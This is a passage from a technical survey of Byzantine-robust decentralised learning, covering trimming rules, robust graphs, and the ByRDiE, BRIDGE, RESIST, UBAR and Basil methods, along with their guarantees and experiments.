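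The method needs n > 3f, as does any other method for this problem. Suppose each terminal starts with a vote, 0 or 1, and uses the loss (x − vote)². If the terminals could find a common minimiser of a weighted sum of the honest losses, they could agree on a vote by rounding it up. But the Byzantine generals cannot reach agreement when a third or more of them are traitors. Trimming, for example, can fail with three terminals. Two honest terminals hold 0 and 1, each at its own minimiser, and the Byzantine terminal sends −1 to the terminal at 0 and 2 to the terminal at 1. Each honest terminal's own model is in the middle of its list, so it drops the other two and never moves.

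### What happens to a false gradient

A false gradient can survive the trimming. Suppose A, B and C have the losses ½(x − 5)², ½(x − 2)² and ½(x − 1)². At their models 1, 2 and 3, their gradients are −4, 0 and 2. D sends A the model −100 with the gradient 1, which lies within the range of the honest gradients. A's sorted gradients are −4, 0, 1 and 2, so it keeps 0 and the false 1, whose midpoint is 0.5. The midpoint of its trimmed models is 1.5, so with a step size of 0.1 its new model is 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.45.

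This does limited harm because the false 1 lies between two honest gradients, 0 and 2. A would have got the same 0.5 from three quarters of B's gradient plus one quarter of C's. In general, if a false gradient survives trimming, at most f − 1 other Byzantine gradients can fill the f places trimmed at each end, so at least one honest gradient is trimmed from each end and the false one lies between them.

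Su and Vaidya turn this into a guarantee about the weights. The midpoint always equals a weighted average of honest gradients in which at least |H| − f honest terminals have a weight of at least

1/(2(|H| − f)).

The factor of two comes from the midpoint. An honest survivor below the midpoint is no farther from it than the smallest survivor is. The largest survivor and the f gradients trimmed from the top make f + 1 values above the midpoint, so at least one of them is honest, and it is at least as far from the midpoint as the largest survivor. A mixture of these two honest gradients that equals the midpoint must therefore give at least half the weight to the nearer one, which is the survivor below the midpoint. Su and Vaidya find such a mixture for each honest survivor, use honest gradients from the trimmed ends to make up for any false survivors, and average the results.

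The earlier impossibility result shows that no algorithm can protect more than |H| − f terminals, so that number is the best possible. The weights may change from round to round, and the theorem guarantees only that the honest models approach each other and approach the set of all minimisers that such weights allow. With A, B and C, two of the three weights must be at least 1/4. The lowest permitted result is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.25 and the highest is ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 2 = 4.25, while the honest optimum is 2.67.

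That is a wide range for four terminals, and adding terminals does not necessarily narrow it. Suppose n = 100 and f = 1. Ninety-eight honest terminals have the loss ½x², one honest terminal has ½(x − 1000)², and the Byzantine terminal acts as if it had that same loss. The average honest loss is lowest at x = 1000/99, or about 10. When all the models equal some x, the gradients are x for 98 terminals and x − 1000 for two. Trimming removes one of each, so the largest remaining gradient is x and the smallest is x − 1000. Their midpoint is x − 500, so the terminals settle at x = 500.

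Every guarantee holds here. The unusual honest terminal has half the weight, and each of the other 98 has 1/196, the guaranteed minimum. Averaging the surviving gradients would have led to about 10.2. The midpoint simplifies the proof, but it lets two extreme reports determine the result regardless of the others.

Much of the difficulty comes from terminals that lie. If terminals can only crash, Su and Vaidya need no trimming, all honest terminals keep equal weights, and a crashed terminal keeps at most that weight. They also report that exactness becomes possible again if enough terminals hold copies of the same losses. The method above assumes that all messages arrive in synchronous rounds. They suspect that without this synchrony a single exchange per round may not be enough, and they only conjecture that a more elaborate exchange would protect |H| − 2f of the weights.

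### Sundaram and Gharesifard's method for incomplete networks

Sundaram and Gharesifard allow some links to be missing, as in the earlier ring, where one terminal controlled the result of plain gossip by repeatedly sending 90. They show that an attacker can also control the result when terminals take gradient steps, whenever its messages can reach everyone through the network. The honest terminals' gradients pull against the false number, but this pull weakens because the steps must shrink for the honest terminals to converge.

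Their remedy is a rule that they call local filtering. In each round an honest terminal does the following:

1. It collects the models of its neighbours.
2. Among the models larger than its own, it discards the f largest, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It does the same with the f smallest among the models below its own.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own model and the remaining ones, and then a gradient step on its own loss, with the gradient computed at that average.

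For example, suppose f = 1 and a terminal whose model is 2 has neighbours whose models are 0, 1, 5 and 9. It discards 0 and 9 and, with equal weights, averages 2, 1 and 5 to get 2.67. A terminal whose model is 10, with the same neighbours, has no higher values to discard, so it discards only the 0 and averages 10, 1, 5 and 9 to get 6.25. A terminal never discards its own model, whereas in Su and Vaidya's method it can.

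In this method, the terminals exchange and trim only models, and each gradient stays with the terminal that computed it. Dong and colleagues wrongly write that the terminals exchange and trim only gradients. If terminals with different models exchanged only gradients, nothing would bring their models closer together.

Filtering prevents a false value from pulling an honest terminal outside the range of the honest models. Suppose a terminal has at most f Byzantine neighbours, and one of them sends a value above every honest model. Only the other Byzantine neighbours can send anything larger, so the false value is among the f largest and the terminal discards it. The same applies to values below every honest model, so any value that survives lies within the honest range. Filtering alone can't guarantee that the honest terminals still use each other's values.

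### Robust graphs

Two groups of four terminals can form a network in which each terminal is linked to all the others in its own group and to exactly one partner in the other group. This network is well connected by ordinary standards, since splitting it requires removing four terminals. But suppose one group holds 0, the other holds 1, each terminal is at its own minimiser, and f = 1. Each terminal at 0 receives a single 1 and discards it as the largest value, and each terminal at 1 discards the single 0 it receives. The groups never move, even though there is no attacker. The ring of nine with three adjacent 9s got stuck in the same way.

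No terminal in the network has enough links outside its own group. Sundaram and Gharesifard use a definition, r-robustness, that requires such a terminal. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of terminals with no member in common, at least one group contains a terminal with r or more neighbours outside that group. In the example, no terminal has more than one neighbour outside its group, so the graph is 1-robust but not 2-robust.

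A better network has six inner terminals, all linked to each other, and two outer terminals, one linked to three of the inner terminals and the other to the remaining three. This graph is 3-robust. Of any two separate groups of terminals, at least one contains at most three inner terminals. If that group contains any inner terminals, each of them has at least three inner neighbours outside the group. If it contains none, each of its outer terminals has three inner neighbours outside the group.

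The definition of (r,s)-robustness also counts how many terminals have such links. For any two separate groups S₁ and S₂, at least one of these must hold:

- every terminal in S₁ has at least r neighbours outside S₁;
- every terminal in S₂ has at least r neighbours outside S₂;
- at least s terminals in the two groups together have at least r neighbours outside their own group.

### How robust must the graph be?

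Suppose the whole network has at most f attackers, and each must send the same value to all its neighbours (the weaker "malicious" type). Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that local filtering then guarantees consensus, whatever the losses and starting values, if and only if the graph is (f + 1, f + 1)-robust.

To see why this is enough, put the terminals in the upper half of the honest range, and any attackers above it, in one group, and do the same for the lower half. By the definition, some honest terminal in one of the groups has at least f + 1 neighbours outside it, because the attackers can occupy at most f of the positions with so many outside links. If this terminal is in the upper group, its outside neighbours all have smaller values. It can discard only f values below its own, so it uses at least one of them and moves inwards. Repeating the argument with slightly narrower groups eventually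 empties one of them of honest terminals, which means that the gap has shrunk. If D(t) is the gap between the largest and smallest honest models and w the smallest weight in any average, then

D(t + |H|) ≤ (1 − w^|H|/2) D(t) + 2|H|δₜ,

where δₜ is the largest gradient step from round t on. The second term disappears as the steps shrink, so the gap goes to zero. The formula says very little about speed. For ten honest terminals and w = 0.1, the guaranteed reduction over ten rounds is one part in 20 billion. Real networks should do far better, but this theorem doesn't show it.

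The condition is also necessary. If a graph is not (f + 1, f + 1)-robust, it has two groups in which at most f terminals have f + 1 or more neighbours outside their own group. Suppose the attacker controls those terminals and keeps their values fixed. Members of one group have minimiser 0 and start at 0, while members of the other have minimiser 1 and start at 1. Terminals in neither group start between 0 and 1, and their losses are flat over that range. Each honest terminal in the two groups has at most f neighbours outside its group and discards all their values, so the two groups never agree.

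Dong and colleagues mistakenly state this condition for Byzantine terminals. It is necessary for them, since they can always behave like malicious ones, but it is not sufficient. The three fully linked terminals from earlier are a counterexample. Their graph is (2,2)-robust, because out of any two separate groups at least one is a single terminal with two neighbours outside, so local filtering should withstand one attacker. But a Byzantine terminal can keep both honest terminals from moving by sending −1 to the one at 0 and 2 to the one at 1. If it had to send −1 to both, the terminal at 1 would discard the −1, average its own value with the 0 and start to move. The proof doesn't cover Byzantine terminals because it puts each attacker in one group according to its value, and a Byzantine terminal can send different values to different neighbours.

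Sundaram and Gharesifard prove separately that, with Byzantine terminals, local filtering reaches consensus if the graph is (2f + 1)-robust and no honest terminal has more than f Byzantine neighbours. The proof rewrites every surviving false value as a mixture of two honest ones, much as Su and Vaidya do with gradients. Each honest terminal then effectively loses the influence of at most 2f neighbours. A (2f + 1)-robust graph can lose that many incoming links at every terminal and still have one terminal whose information reaches all the others, which is enough for the models to reach consensus.

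The limit of f Byzantine terminals applies to each neighbourhood, so the total across the network can be much larger. In the network with six inner and two outer terminals, f = 1, but both outer terminals, a quarter of the network, can be Byzantine because each inner terminal is linked to only one of them. The theorem also covers networks with f Byzantine terminals in total, since no terminal can then have more than f of them as neighbours.

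Requiring (2f + 1)-robustness may make the graph denser than necessary. A fully linked network of n terminals is r-robust only for r up to half of n, rounded up, so the condition requires n > 4f. Su and Vaidya need only n > 3f, though with a slightly different rule. With one Byzantine terminal, they need at least four terminals instead of five.

### Where the honest terminals end up

Under either graph condition, with the matching type of attacker, the honest models end up between the smallest and largest honest minimisers, provided that the step sizes again shrink to zero while their sum is infinite. Above the largest minimiser, every honest gradient is positive and pushes the model down, and filtering stops false values from pushing it back up. This guarantee is weaker than Su and Vaidya's. For minimisers 5, 2 and 1, it allows any value from 1 to 5, while theirs allows only 1.25 to 4.25.

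The honest terminals may also never settle on one value. In an example from Sundaram and Gharesifard, five terminals are fully linked. Three honest terminals have the loss x², a fourth honest terminal has (x − 9)², and the fifth is malicious. The malicious terminal first copies the value of the three. The fourth terminal's value is then the largest the three receive, so they discard it and all the honest terminals drift towards 0. When they are close, the malicious terminal switches to a value above the fourth terminal's. The three now discard the malicious value and use the fourth terminal's, so all the honest terminals drift upwards. Then the malicious terminal switches back. The honest terminals agree more and more closely, but their common value swings back and forth forever.

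How far can the result be from the honest optimum? Sundaram and Gharesifard answer with a worst case that applies to every algorithm whose result is sure to lie between the honest minimisers. Let T be the largest set of terminals that could all be Byzantine without giving any terminal outside the set more than f Byzantine neighbours. Suppose the terminals in T report the minimiser b and the others have the minimiser a. If T is Byzantine, all honest minimisers equal a, so the algorithm has to return a. If T is honest, the messages are the same, so it still returns a, but the correct answer is now a + (|T|/n)(b − a). The error is

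(|T|/n)·|b − a|,

and the average loss is too high by the square of this.

In the eight-terminal network, T consists of the two outer terminals. If their minimiser is 8 and the other six have a minimiser of 0, the honest optimum is 2, but the algorithm returns 0. The average loss is then 16 instead of 12. All eight terminals are honest in this example, so the algorithm's protection against attacks raises the loss even when there is no attack.

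In a fully linked network, T has only f members, and this error is small when f is small compared with n. The error is also small in large random graphs with enough links, where the share of terminals in T tends to zero. For other graphs, finding the size of T is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known or expected, so a designer may not be able to tell how exposed a large network is. The formula also gives only a lower bound on the worst error. The only upper limit the two authors prove for local filtering is the range of the honest minimisers, and they leave a sharper one to future research.

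### One parameter, convex losses and exact gradients

Sundaram and Gharesifard say openly that they restrict themselves to a single number because of the complications that adversaries bring. Trimming needs values that can be sorted from smallest to largest, and vectors have no such order. Sorting each coordinate separately is possible, but the guarantees do not simply carry over. With several parameters, even the honest optimum can lie outside the region spanned by the honest minimisers. Take two honest terminals with parameters u and v and the losses

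u² + v² and (u − 1)² + (u − 1)v + v².

Their minimisers are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so every point between them has v = 0. The sum of the losses is lowest at (7/15, 2/15). A method that always stayed between the honest minimisers would therefore miss the right answer.

The proofs depend just as much on convexity. Suppose every honest loss has a deep valley at 0 and a shallow one at 10. At 8, every honest gradient step moves towards 10, away from the best model, so the honest terminals can agree on 10 even without an attack. Neural network losses are not convex, so the guarantees do not apply to them. Both proofs also require bounded gradients, which excludes ordinary squared error unless its slope is capped far from the minimum.

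Finally, both methods use the exact gradient in every round. The sampled gradients of SGD are usually not zero even at the minimum. This is a particular problem for Su and Vaidya's midpoint, which depends on only two of the surviving gradients. With random samples, those two may be the noisiest. Dong and colleagues left stochastic versions of secure decentralised learning to future research.

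## How was trimming extended from one number to a whole model?

When the model is a single number, trimming keeps each honest terminal's average between the smallest and largest honest values. For vectors, the natural equivalent of that range is the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For three vectors with two entries each, the hull is the triangle with those vectors as its corners. But terminals that repeatedly exchange and average vectors are guaranteed to reach consensus inside the hull only if there are at least (d + 2)f + 1 terminals, where d is the number of parameters.

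### Why a large model cannot stay inside the hull

For two parameters and one Byzantine terminal the formula gives 5, so four terminals should fail. Suppose three honest terminals hold (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the Byzantine terminal sends each of them a copy of its own vector. The terminal at (0, 0) then has two copies of (0, 0), plus (1, 0) and (0, 1). It knows that its own vector is honest, but any one of the others may be false. If (1, 0) is false, its next model must lie on the line from (0, 0) to (0, 1). If (0, 1) is false, its next model must lie on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The only point on both lines is (0, 0), so the terminal can't move. The other two are stuck for the same reason. (The argument assumes that a terminal uses only the vectors of the current round, as it does in all the methods below.)

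The trick works for any d and f. If f honest terminals sit at each of d + 1 corners, and f Byzantine terminals send each honest terminal a copy of its own vector, then there are (d + 2)f terminals and none of the honest ones can move. With a million parameters and f = 1, a network would need at least 1,000,003 terminals. A network of 20 terminals with f = 2 could train a model of at most seven parameters. Terminals that first agree on a common list of vectors need slightly fewer (more than (d + 1)f, as shown earlier), because agreement stops the attacker from sending them different vectors.

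Learning can use a looser constraint than the hull. When terminals must agree on a position that they have all measured, the starting vectors are the data, and an answer outside the hull may be absurd. In training, the starting models are often random, and the information comes from the gradients. The best model may even lie outside the hull of the honest minimisers, as the two-parameter example in the previous section showed. So the methods below only keep each parameter, before the gradient step, within the range of the honest values for that parameter. This replaces the hull with a box around it. A terminal needs 2f + 1 neighbours to trim this way, however many parameters the model has, although the network must also have enough links.

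### ByRDiE: one parameter at a time

Sorting each parameter's values separately avoids the problem that vectors have no natural order. But Yang and colleagues point out that the best value of one parameter usually depends on the others, which is a further obstacle.

For example, the loss (u − v)² + (v − 1)² is lowest at u = v = 1. Suppose both parameters start at 0 and two programs optimise them independently. The first holds v at 0 and returns u = 0, while the second holds u at 0 and returns v = 0.5. The combined result, (0, 0.5), is not the minimum. If the programs instead take turns, each using the other's latest value, v becomes 0.5, then u becomes 0.5, v becomes 0.75, u becomes 0.75, and so on towards 1.

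ByRDiE is based on coordinate descent, which updates one parameter at a time. All terminals work on the same parameter at once. They exchange its current values, trim them as in the scalar methods, average the rest and take a gradient step in that parameter alone before moving to the next. Yang and colleagues report that, for strictly convex and smooth losses and data from a common source, the honest terminals' models converge to the best model for that source.

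This method is slow because training needs many sweeps through the model, and each sweep takes d exchanges across the whole network. Each exchange requires a fresh gradient computation at every terminal, and the exchanges can't run in parallel because each depends on the one before. If an exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the messages alone take 78 seconds per sweep for the 7,840 weights of the simple digit classifier, about 20 minutes for a small image network with 122,410 parameters, and nearly three hours for a model with a million.

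### BRIDGE: every parameter in one round

Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, removed this bottleneck by trimming all the parameters in the same round. Terminal j sends its whole model to its neighbours once and computes one gradient. For each parameter k, it drops the f largest and f smallest values among those its neighbours sent, and sets

xⱼₖ(t + 1) = (1/(nⱼ − 2f + 1)) Σ xᵢₖ(t) − ηₜ gⱼₖ(t).

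Here nⱼ is the number of neighbours of terminal j, and gⱼ is the exact gradient of the terminal's own loss at its old model xⱼ(t). The sum runs over the terminal itself and the neighbours whose k-th value was not trimmed.

In BRIDGE, as in Sundaram and Gharesifard's local filtering, a terminal never discards its own value. The two methods differ when that value is extreme. In the earlier example of local filtering, a terminal at 10 with neighbours at 0, 1, 5 and 9 discarded only the 0 and moved to 6.25. In BRIDGE it also discards the 9 and moves to 5.33, the average of 10, 1 and 5.

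A sweep of ByRDiE and a round of BRIDGE both send d numbers over each link in each direction. But BRIDGE needs only one exchange and one gradient, while ByRDiE needs d of each. A single exchange therefore replaces the three hours of waiting, and the time it takes depends mainly on how fast the link can carry a million numbers.

### A model that nobody sent

Because the terminal trims each parameter separately, one neighbour may survive in the first coordinate and another in the second. Suppose a model predicts y = u·v·x and the correct slope is 4, so any pair with u·v = 4 is perfect. An honest terminal holds (2, 2), its two honest neighbours hold (1, 4) and (4, 1), and a Byzantine neighbour sends (5, 5). With f = 1, the terminal processes the two columns like this:

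| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Values from neighbours | 1, 4, 5 | 4, 1, 5 |
| Value that survives | 4 | 4 |
| Terminal's own value | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

The survivors form the vector (4, 4), and the final average is (3, 3). Nobody sent either vector. All three honest models predicted a slope of 4, but the averaged model predicts 9. Both of its entries are between 1 and 4, so it lies in the box of honest values, but it is outside the triangle formed by the honest models. The gradient step doesn't help in this round, because BRIDGE computes the gradient at the old model (2, 2), where the loss is already at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

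Averaging itself causes some of the damage, since the plain average of the three honest models would have predicted about 5.4. Averaging is risky when parameters work only in combination, as in neural networks, and coordinate-wise trimming adds to that risk. The risk matters most when the honest models are far apart, for example because they started from different random values or because their data differ. As the models get closer together, the box and the possible error both shrink.

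In a large model, two points in the box can still be far apart. If the honest values differ by at most 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the distance between two such points can be as large as 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10.

### Other rules in the same framework

Fang and colleagues call the trimmed-mean version BRIDGE-T and define three others, each of which replaces the trimmed mean with another rule from the server setting. The last column of the table gives the minimum number of neighbours for f = 4.

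| Variant | How a terminal combines models | Minimum neighbours | f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE-T | trimmed mean in each coordinate | 2f + 1 | 9 |
| BRIDGE-M | median in each coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| BRIDGE-K | Krum, which returns one neighbour's whole model | f + 3 | 7 |
| BRIDGE-B | Bulyan, which selects neighbours with Krum and then trims | max(4f, 3f + 2) + 1 | 17 |

BRIDGE-K always outputs a model that some neighbour sent, so it can't produce a mixture like (3, 3). But it ignores every other model in that round, including the terminal's own. Krum and Bulyan compare every pair of models, so their computation grows with the square of the number of neighbours, while that of the trimmed mean and the median grows linearly.

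The minimum neighbour counts for BRIDGE-M and BRIDGE-K only ensure that a terminal can evaluate the formula, not that doing so is safe. With f = 4 and seven neighbours, Krum scores each model by its distance to the 7 − 4 − 2 = 1 nearest other model. Two Byzantine neighbours that send the same false vector are at distance zero from each other, so they get the best possible score and Krum picks their vector. At a server, Krum requires at least 2f + 3 terminals, which is 11 for f = 4. For the same f, BRIDGE-B needs 17 neighbours, so a network of 20 terminals has to be almost fully linked. Only BRIDGE-T has a proof of convergence, and Fang and colleagues say that each of the others would need its own analysis.

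### What BRIDGE-T guarantees

BRIDGE-T needs a network with spare links, like the robust graphs of the previous section. After all Byzantine terminals and f further incoming links to each honest terminal are removed, at least f + 1 honest terminals must still have a path to every other honest terminal, no matter which links were removed. A fully linked network meets this condition whenever n > 3f. For example, with four terminals, one of them Byzantine, each of the three honest terminals keeps one incoming link, and at least two of them can still reach the others however those links are arranged.

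Checking the condition on other graphs is hard. If 48 honest terminals have 23 honest neighbours each and f = 2, there are 253 ways to remove two links at one terminal and about 10¹¹⁵ combinations across the network. Fang and colleagues call efficient checking an open problem. They found that random graphs often meet the condition if every terminal has more than 2f neighbours, and relied on this to generate graphs for their experiments.

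Under this condition, with bounded gradients and suitably shrinking steps, BRIDGE-T brings the honest models together whether or not the losses are convex. If the steps shrink like 1/t, the remaining disagreement is of order √d/t. The proof tracks progress over blocks of rounds, and the length of each block is the number of honest terminals times the number of link combinations. This makes the constant in the bound too large to predict how long training takes.

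Accuracy requires more. The theorem assumes that every terminal draws its N training examples independently from the same source, and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The honest models then approach the best model for that source, up to an error of order

√(d‖α‖²/N),

apart from a logarithmic factor. The vector α holds the weights that the honest terminals effectively have in the result. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, and ‖α‖² is the sum of their squares.

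This sum determines how much the terminals gain by cooperating. Suppose 48 honest terminals have 1,200 examples each. With equal weights, ‖α‖² is 1/48, and the error is what one would expect from all 57,600 examples together. If eight terminals share all the weight equally, the error is what one would expect from 9,600 examples. If one terminal has all the weight, the error is what one would expect from its own 1,200, so cooperating gains nothing. Fang and colleagues describe α as unknown and dependent on the problem, and the theorem does not exclude the last case, so cooperating can reduce the error but is not guaranteed to.

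They also prove a version for nonconvex losses. It requires the models to start close to a point with zero gradient and the expected loss to be strongly convex around every such point. The second condition excludes saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction. The loss of a neural network normally has many saddle points, so the theorem doesn't really cover neural networks. It still goes further than the analysis of ByRDiE, which was limited to convex losses.

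### RESIST: several rounds of trimming before each gradient step

*RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) keeps the trimmed mean but changes the schedule and the assumed attacker. Terminals exchange and trim their models J − 1 times in a row, then each takes one gradient step on its own. With J = 2, the method is almost the same as BRIDGE-T, but the step size is fixed and each terminal computes its gradient at the trimmed model. In the example above, a terminal that had just moved to (3, 3) would compute its gradient there and start to correct the slope of 9 immediately.

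A larger J gives the models more time to become similar before the gradients separate them again. It also reduces computation. With J = 5, 800 exchanges involve 200 gradient steps, whereas a method that takes a gradient step after every exchange needs 800.

The attacker in RESIST is a man in the middle that controls links instead of terminals. All terminals are honest, but in each round the attacker may replace the messages on up to f of the links into each terminal, and it can choose different links in the next round. Since all terminals' data are trusted, the goal is to minimise the average loss of all terminals, not just of an honest subset.

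If the attacker always rewrites everything one terminal sends, that terminal's neighbours can't distinguish it from a Byzantine one, so Fang and colleagues treat the Byzantine case as a special case in which the attacked links stay fixed. Suppose instead that a terminal has five neighbours and the attacker falsifies one incoming message per round, from a different neighbour each time. An analysis that treats every attacked link as permanently bad would soon count all five as bad. RESIST needs only f = 1, so for each parameter the terminal drops two of the five values and averages the other three with its own. Fang and colleagues' proofs cover both moving and fixed attacks, but they don't claim that moving attacks do more harm.

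The convergence results depend on the loss:

- For strongly convex losses, the distance to the best model shrinks geometrically, by at least a constant factor per block of J rounds, until it reaches a floor. The floor depends on the step size, on how much the local losses differ and on how far trimming departs from exact averaging. If all local losses are identical, there is no floor.
- Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the excess loss also shrinks geometrically to a floor.
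- For other smooth losses, including non-convex ones, the gradient shrinks more slowly, again up to a residual error, if the steps decrease over time. With constant steps there is a guarantee for a fixed number of rounds.

A geometric rate is faster than the 1/t rate that BRIDGE gets from shrinking steps. To reduce the error a thousandfold, a method that removes 10% of it per round needs 66 rounds, while one whose error falls like 1/t needs a thousand times as many rounds as it has already taken. REDGRAF, a framework by Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram, had a geometric guarantee before RESIST did, for strongly convex losses and Byzantine terminals. But according to Fang and colleagues, its theorem for the trimmed mean effectively applies to large models only if the loss curves almost equally in all directions, which is rare.

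### The experiments

Yang and colleagues compared ByRDiE, the four variants of BRIDGE and plain decentralised gradient descent on the MNIST digits. The network had 20 terminals with 2,000 images each. Any two terminals were linked with a probability of one half, but each terminal needed at least nine neighbours so that Bulyan could run. The model was the linear classifier with 7,840 weights. Two terminals were Byzantine and sent random numbers between −1 and 0 for every weight. The results were averaged over ten runs.

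Plain gradient descent collapsed under the attack, while the secure methods did about as well as they had without it. Krum was the weakest secure method. With no attackers, ByRDiE and Krum fell behind plain gradient descent, and the others nearly matched it. The results plot accuracy against how many numbers each terminal had sent, which favours ByRDiE. ByRDiE sends no more numbers per sweep than BRIDGE sends per round, so the plots don't reflect its thousands of extra exchanges and gradient computations.

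A second experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a neural network with 122,410 parameters. ByRDiE was too slow to include. Four of the 20 terminals were Byzantine and alternated between sending tiny random values and values up to 20. BRIDGE ran on a network where each possible link existed with probability 0.7. It was competitive with the server-based rules and converged faster. Yang and colleagues warn that the dense network may explain part of this result.

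The rankings also changed between the two experiments. The median and the trimmed mean did worst with a server on CIFAR-10, while Krum did worst without one on MNIST. This difference can't be attributed to the missing server, because the dataset, the model and the attack also changed. Bulyan did well in both experiments, but it requires the most neighbours.

Fang and colleagues tested BRIDGE on a larger network of 50 terminals, with 1,200 MNIST images at each and links between half of all pairs. Two or four of the terminals sent random vectors. The researchers report competitive results with both a linear classifier and a neural network. They also tested RESIST and found its accuracy on MNIST comparable to that of other methods. On CIFAR-10, a larger J could speed up RESIST's convergence, up to a point that depended on the problem.

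The MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparisons by Yang and colleagues and the linear-classifier test of BRIDGE share two weaknesses. First, the Byzantine terminals sent random vectors, a mild attack compared with computing false values from the honest models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack was by no means the most potent in all decentralised settings. Second, every terminal had a random sample of the same images.

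### Do the guarantees apply to real devices?

Phones hold different text and photos, and hospitals treat different patients, so the assumption that all data comes from a common source is false in many of the settings that motivate decentralised learning. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) make this objection to BRIDGE in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*. They add that when terminals average their neighbours' models on a sparse graph, even robustly, they get a biased estimate of the honest mean.

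The proof for BRIDGE-T shows why the assumption matters. The weights α can differ between parameters, because different neighbours survive trimming in different coordinates. If all terminals have nearly the same loss, these differences hardly matter, because the slopes of the losses are all zero at about the same point. Otherwise, the terminals may end up at a model that doesn't minimise any combination of their losses.

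The previous section ended with two losses, u² + v² and (u − 1)² + (u − 1)v + v². In an extreme case, trimming could give the first terminal all the weight for u and the second all the weight for v. The first loss has zero slope in u at u = 0, and the second then has zero slope in v at v = 0.5. The models would settle at (0, 0.5), where the average loss is 0.5, compared with 0.23 at the honest optimum, (7/15, 2/15). No weighted sum of the two losses is lowest at (0, 0.5), so the result does not meet even the weaker goal that Su and Vaidya set for a single number.

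The assumption also limits the guarantee to the case where terminals need each other least, because each could approach the right model by training alone. A hospital that never sees a certain disease can't learn to recognise it alone, and BRIDGE's accuracy guarantee doesn't cover whether it can learn to do so from its neighbours.

The consensus theorem for BRIDGE-T holds for any data, and both BRIDGE and RESIST have been tested with data that differed between terminals. Fang and colleagues report that RESIST remained robust in their experiments. Their convergence theorems also allow each terminal to have a different loss, though the floor is then higher. But their guarantees for unseen data still assume that all terminals' data come from a common source, and they leave the general case to future work. They mention one difficulty with that case: if terminals sample from different populations,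 somebody first has to decide which average of those populations the model should serve.

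## Can a terminal use its own model and data to judge its neighbours?

Trimming compares the neighbours' values with each other, so it needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood and a guessed value of f. But a terminal can also measure how far a received model is from its own, or compute that model's loss on its own training data. In principle, either test could work even if most of the neighbours were Byzantine.

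### UBAR: nearest first, then lowest loss

Guo and colleagues use both tests in UBAR because they consider neither sufficient alone. Comparing distances is cheap but misses harmful models that lie close to honest ones, while a loss test can catch them but takes longer. In each round, terminal i does the following:

1. It exchanges models with its nᵢ neighbours and draws a random batch from its own data.
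2. It keeps the ρᵢnᵢ models nearest to its own model xᵢ, where ρᵢ is the share of its neighbours that it assumes to be honest.
3. Of these, it keeps the models whose loss on the batch is no higher than that of xᵢ. If there are none, it keeps the one with the lowest loss.
4. It averages the models it kept, calls the result Rᵢ, and sets xᵢ ← αxᵢ + (1 − α)Rᵢ − ηgᵢ, where gᵢ is its gradient at the old xᵢ and α is the weight of its own model.

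UBAR assumes that all data come from a common source and that the honest terminals form a connected graph. A terminal that doesn't know ρᵢ can assume that only one neighbour is honest and set ρᵢ = 1/nᵢ, but it then keeps only the model nearest its own. A Byzantine neighbour can supply that model in every round by sending a near copy of the terminal's own, so the terminal learns nothing from its neighbours.

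Guo and colleagues prove that the computation per round is of order nᵢd, but they have no convergence theorem and rely on experiments instead. They trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 30 honest terminals, added Byzantine ones, and recorded the accuracy of the worst honest terminal. UBAR still succeeded when half of all terminals were Byzantine. With that many, BRIDGE and the serverless versions of Krum, Bulyan and the median all failed against flipped signs and against a subtler attack that sends models resembling the honest ones.

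UBAR did worse in a later test. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; a different Fang from BRIDGE's first author) ran it on MNIST with 20 terminals, four of them malicious. The worst honest terminal misclassified 14% of the test images under most attacks, but 90% under a data-poisoning attack called Feature, which is no better than guessing. One malicious terminal in ten was enough to cause this failure. The result is puzzling, since a model trained on corrupted data should have a high loss on clean data.

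### Basil: the best model on a ring

Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr (2021), in *Basil*, keep only the loss test. The terminals take turns in a fixed order, as if they sat in a ring, although any of them can send a message to any other. They agree on the order by shuffling the list of terminals with the same random seed. Each turn goes like this:

```
when terminal i's turn comes:
    C = latest models from the S terminals before i
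    y = the model in C with the lowest loss on a batch of i's data
    x = y − η · (gradient of the loss on that batch, at y)
    send x to the next S terminals
```

With S = f + 1, every terminal has at least one honest model to choose from, even if all the Byzantine terminals sit in a row. Fewer are usually enough, because a random order seldom puts S Byzantine terminals next to each other. With N terminals, the probability of this is at most

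f!(N − S)! / ((f − S)!(N − 1)!).

For 100 terminals, 33 of them Byzantine, this is about 0.05% for S = 10 and 9% for S = 6. In simulations with S = 2, training failed every time.

The convergence theorem assumes a convex loss, data from a common source and a step size of 1/L, where L is the smoothness constant. After T honest updates, the average x̄ of the models along the way satisfies

E[F(x̄)] − F(x*) ≤ L‖x⁰ − x*‖²/(2T) + σ²/L,

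where x⁰ is the starting model, x* the best model and σ² the variance of the sampled gradients. Elkordy and colleagues call this linear convergence. In the usual terminology it is sublinear, because the first term shrinks only like 1/T, and the second doesn't shrink at all.

The proof also has two weak points. First, it assumes that every false model has a higher loss than the honest ones, so it shows that Basil works if the loss test works. Second, it includes the claim that the newest honest model has the lowest expected loss whenever the step size is at least 1/L. The condition should set a maximum step size instead of a minimum, because large steps can overshoot. For the loss ½x², L is 1, and a step size of 3 takes the model from 1 to −2 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 2.

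Without any attack, Basil did worse than a plain ring in which each terminal trains whatever model it has just received. Elkordy and colleagues explain that a terminal comparing models on a small batch of data sometimes picks an older model over the newest one, and so loses the training steps made since.

Under attack, the plain ring performed badly and Basil performed well. With 100 terminals, 33 of them Byzantine, Basil scored about 16 percentage points higher than UBAR on CIFAR-10 and needed about 100 rounds to reach the accuracy that UBAR reached in 500. The loss test probably explains only part of this advantage, because a model on a ring collects a gradient step from every honest terminal it passes, while in UBAR each step spreads by one link per round.

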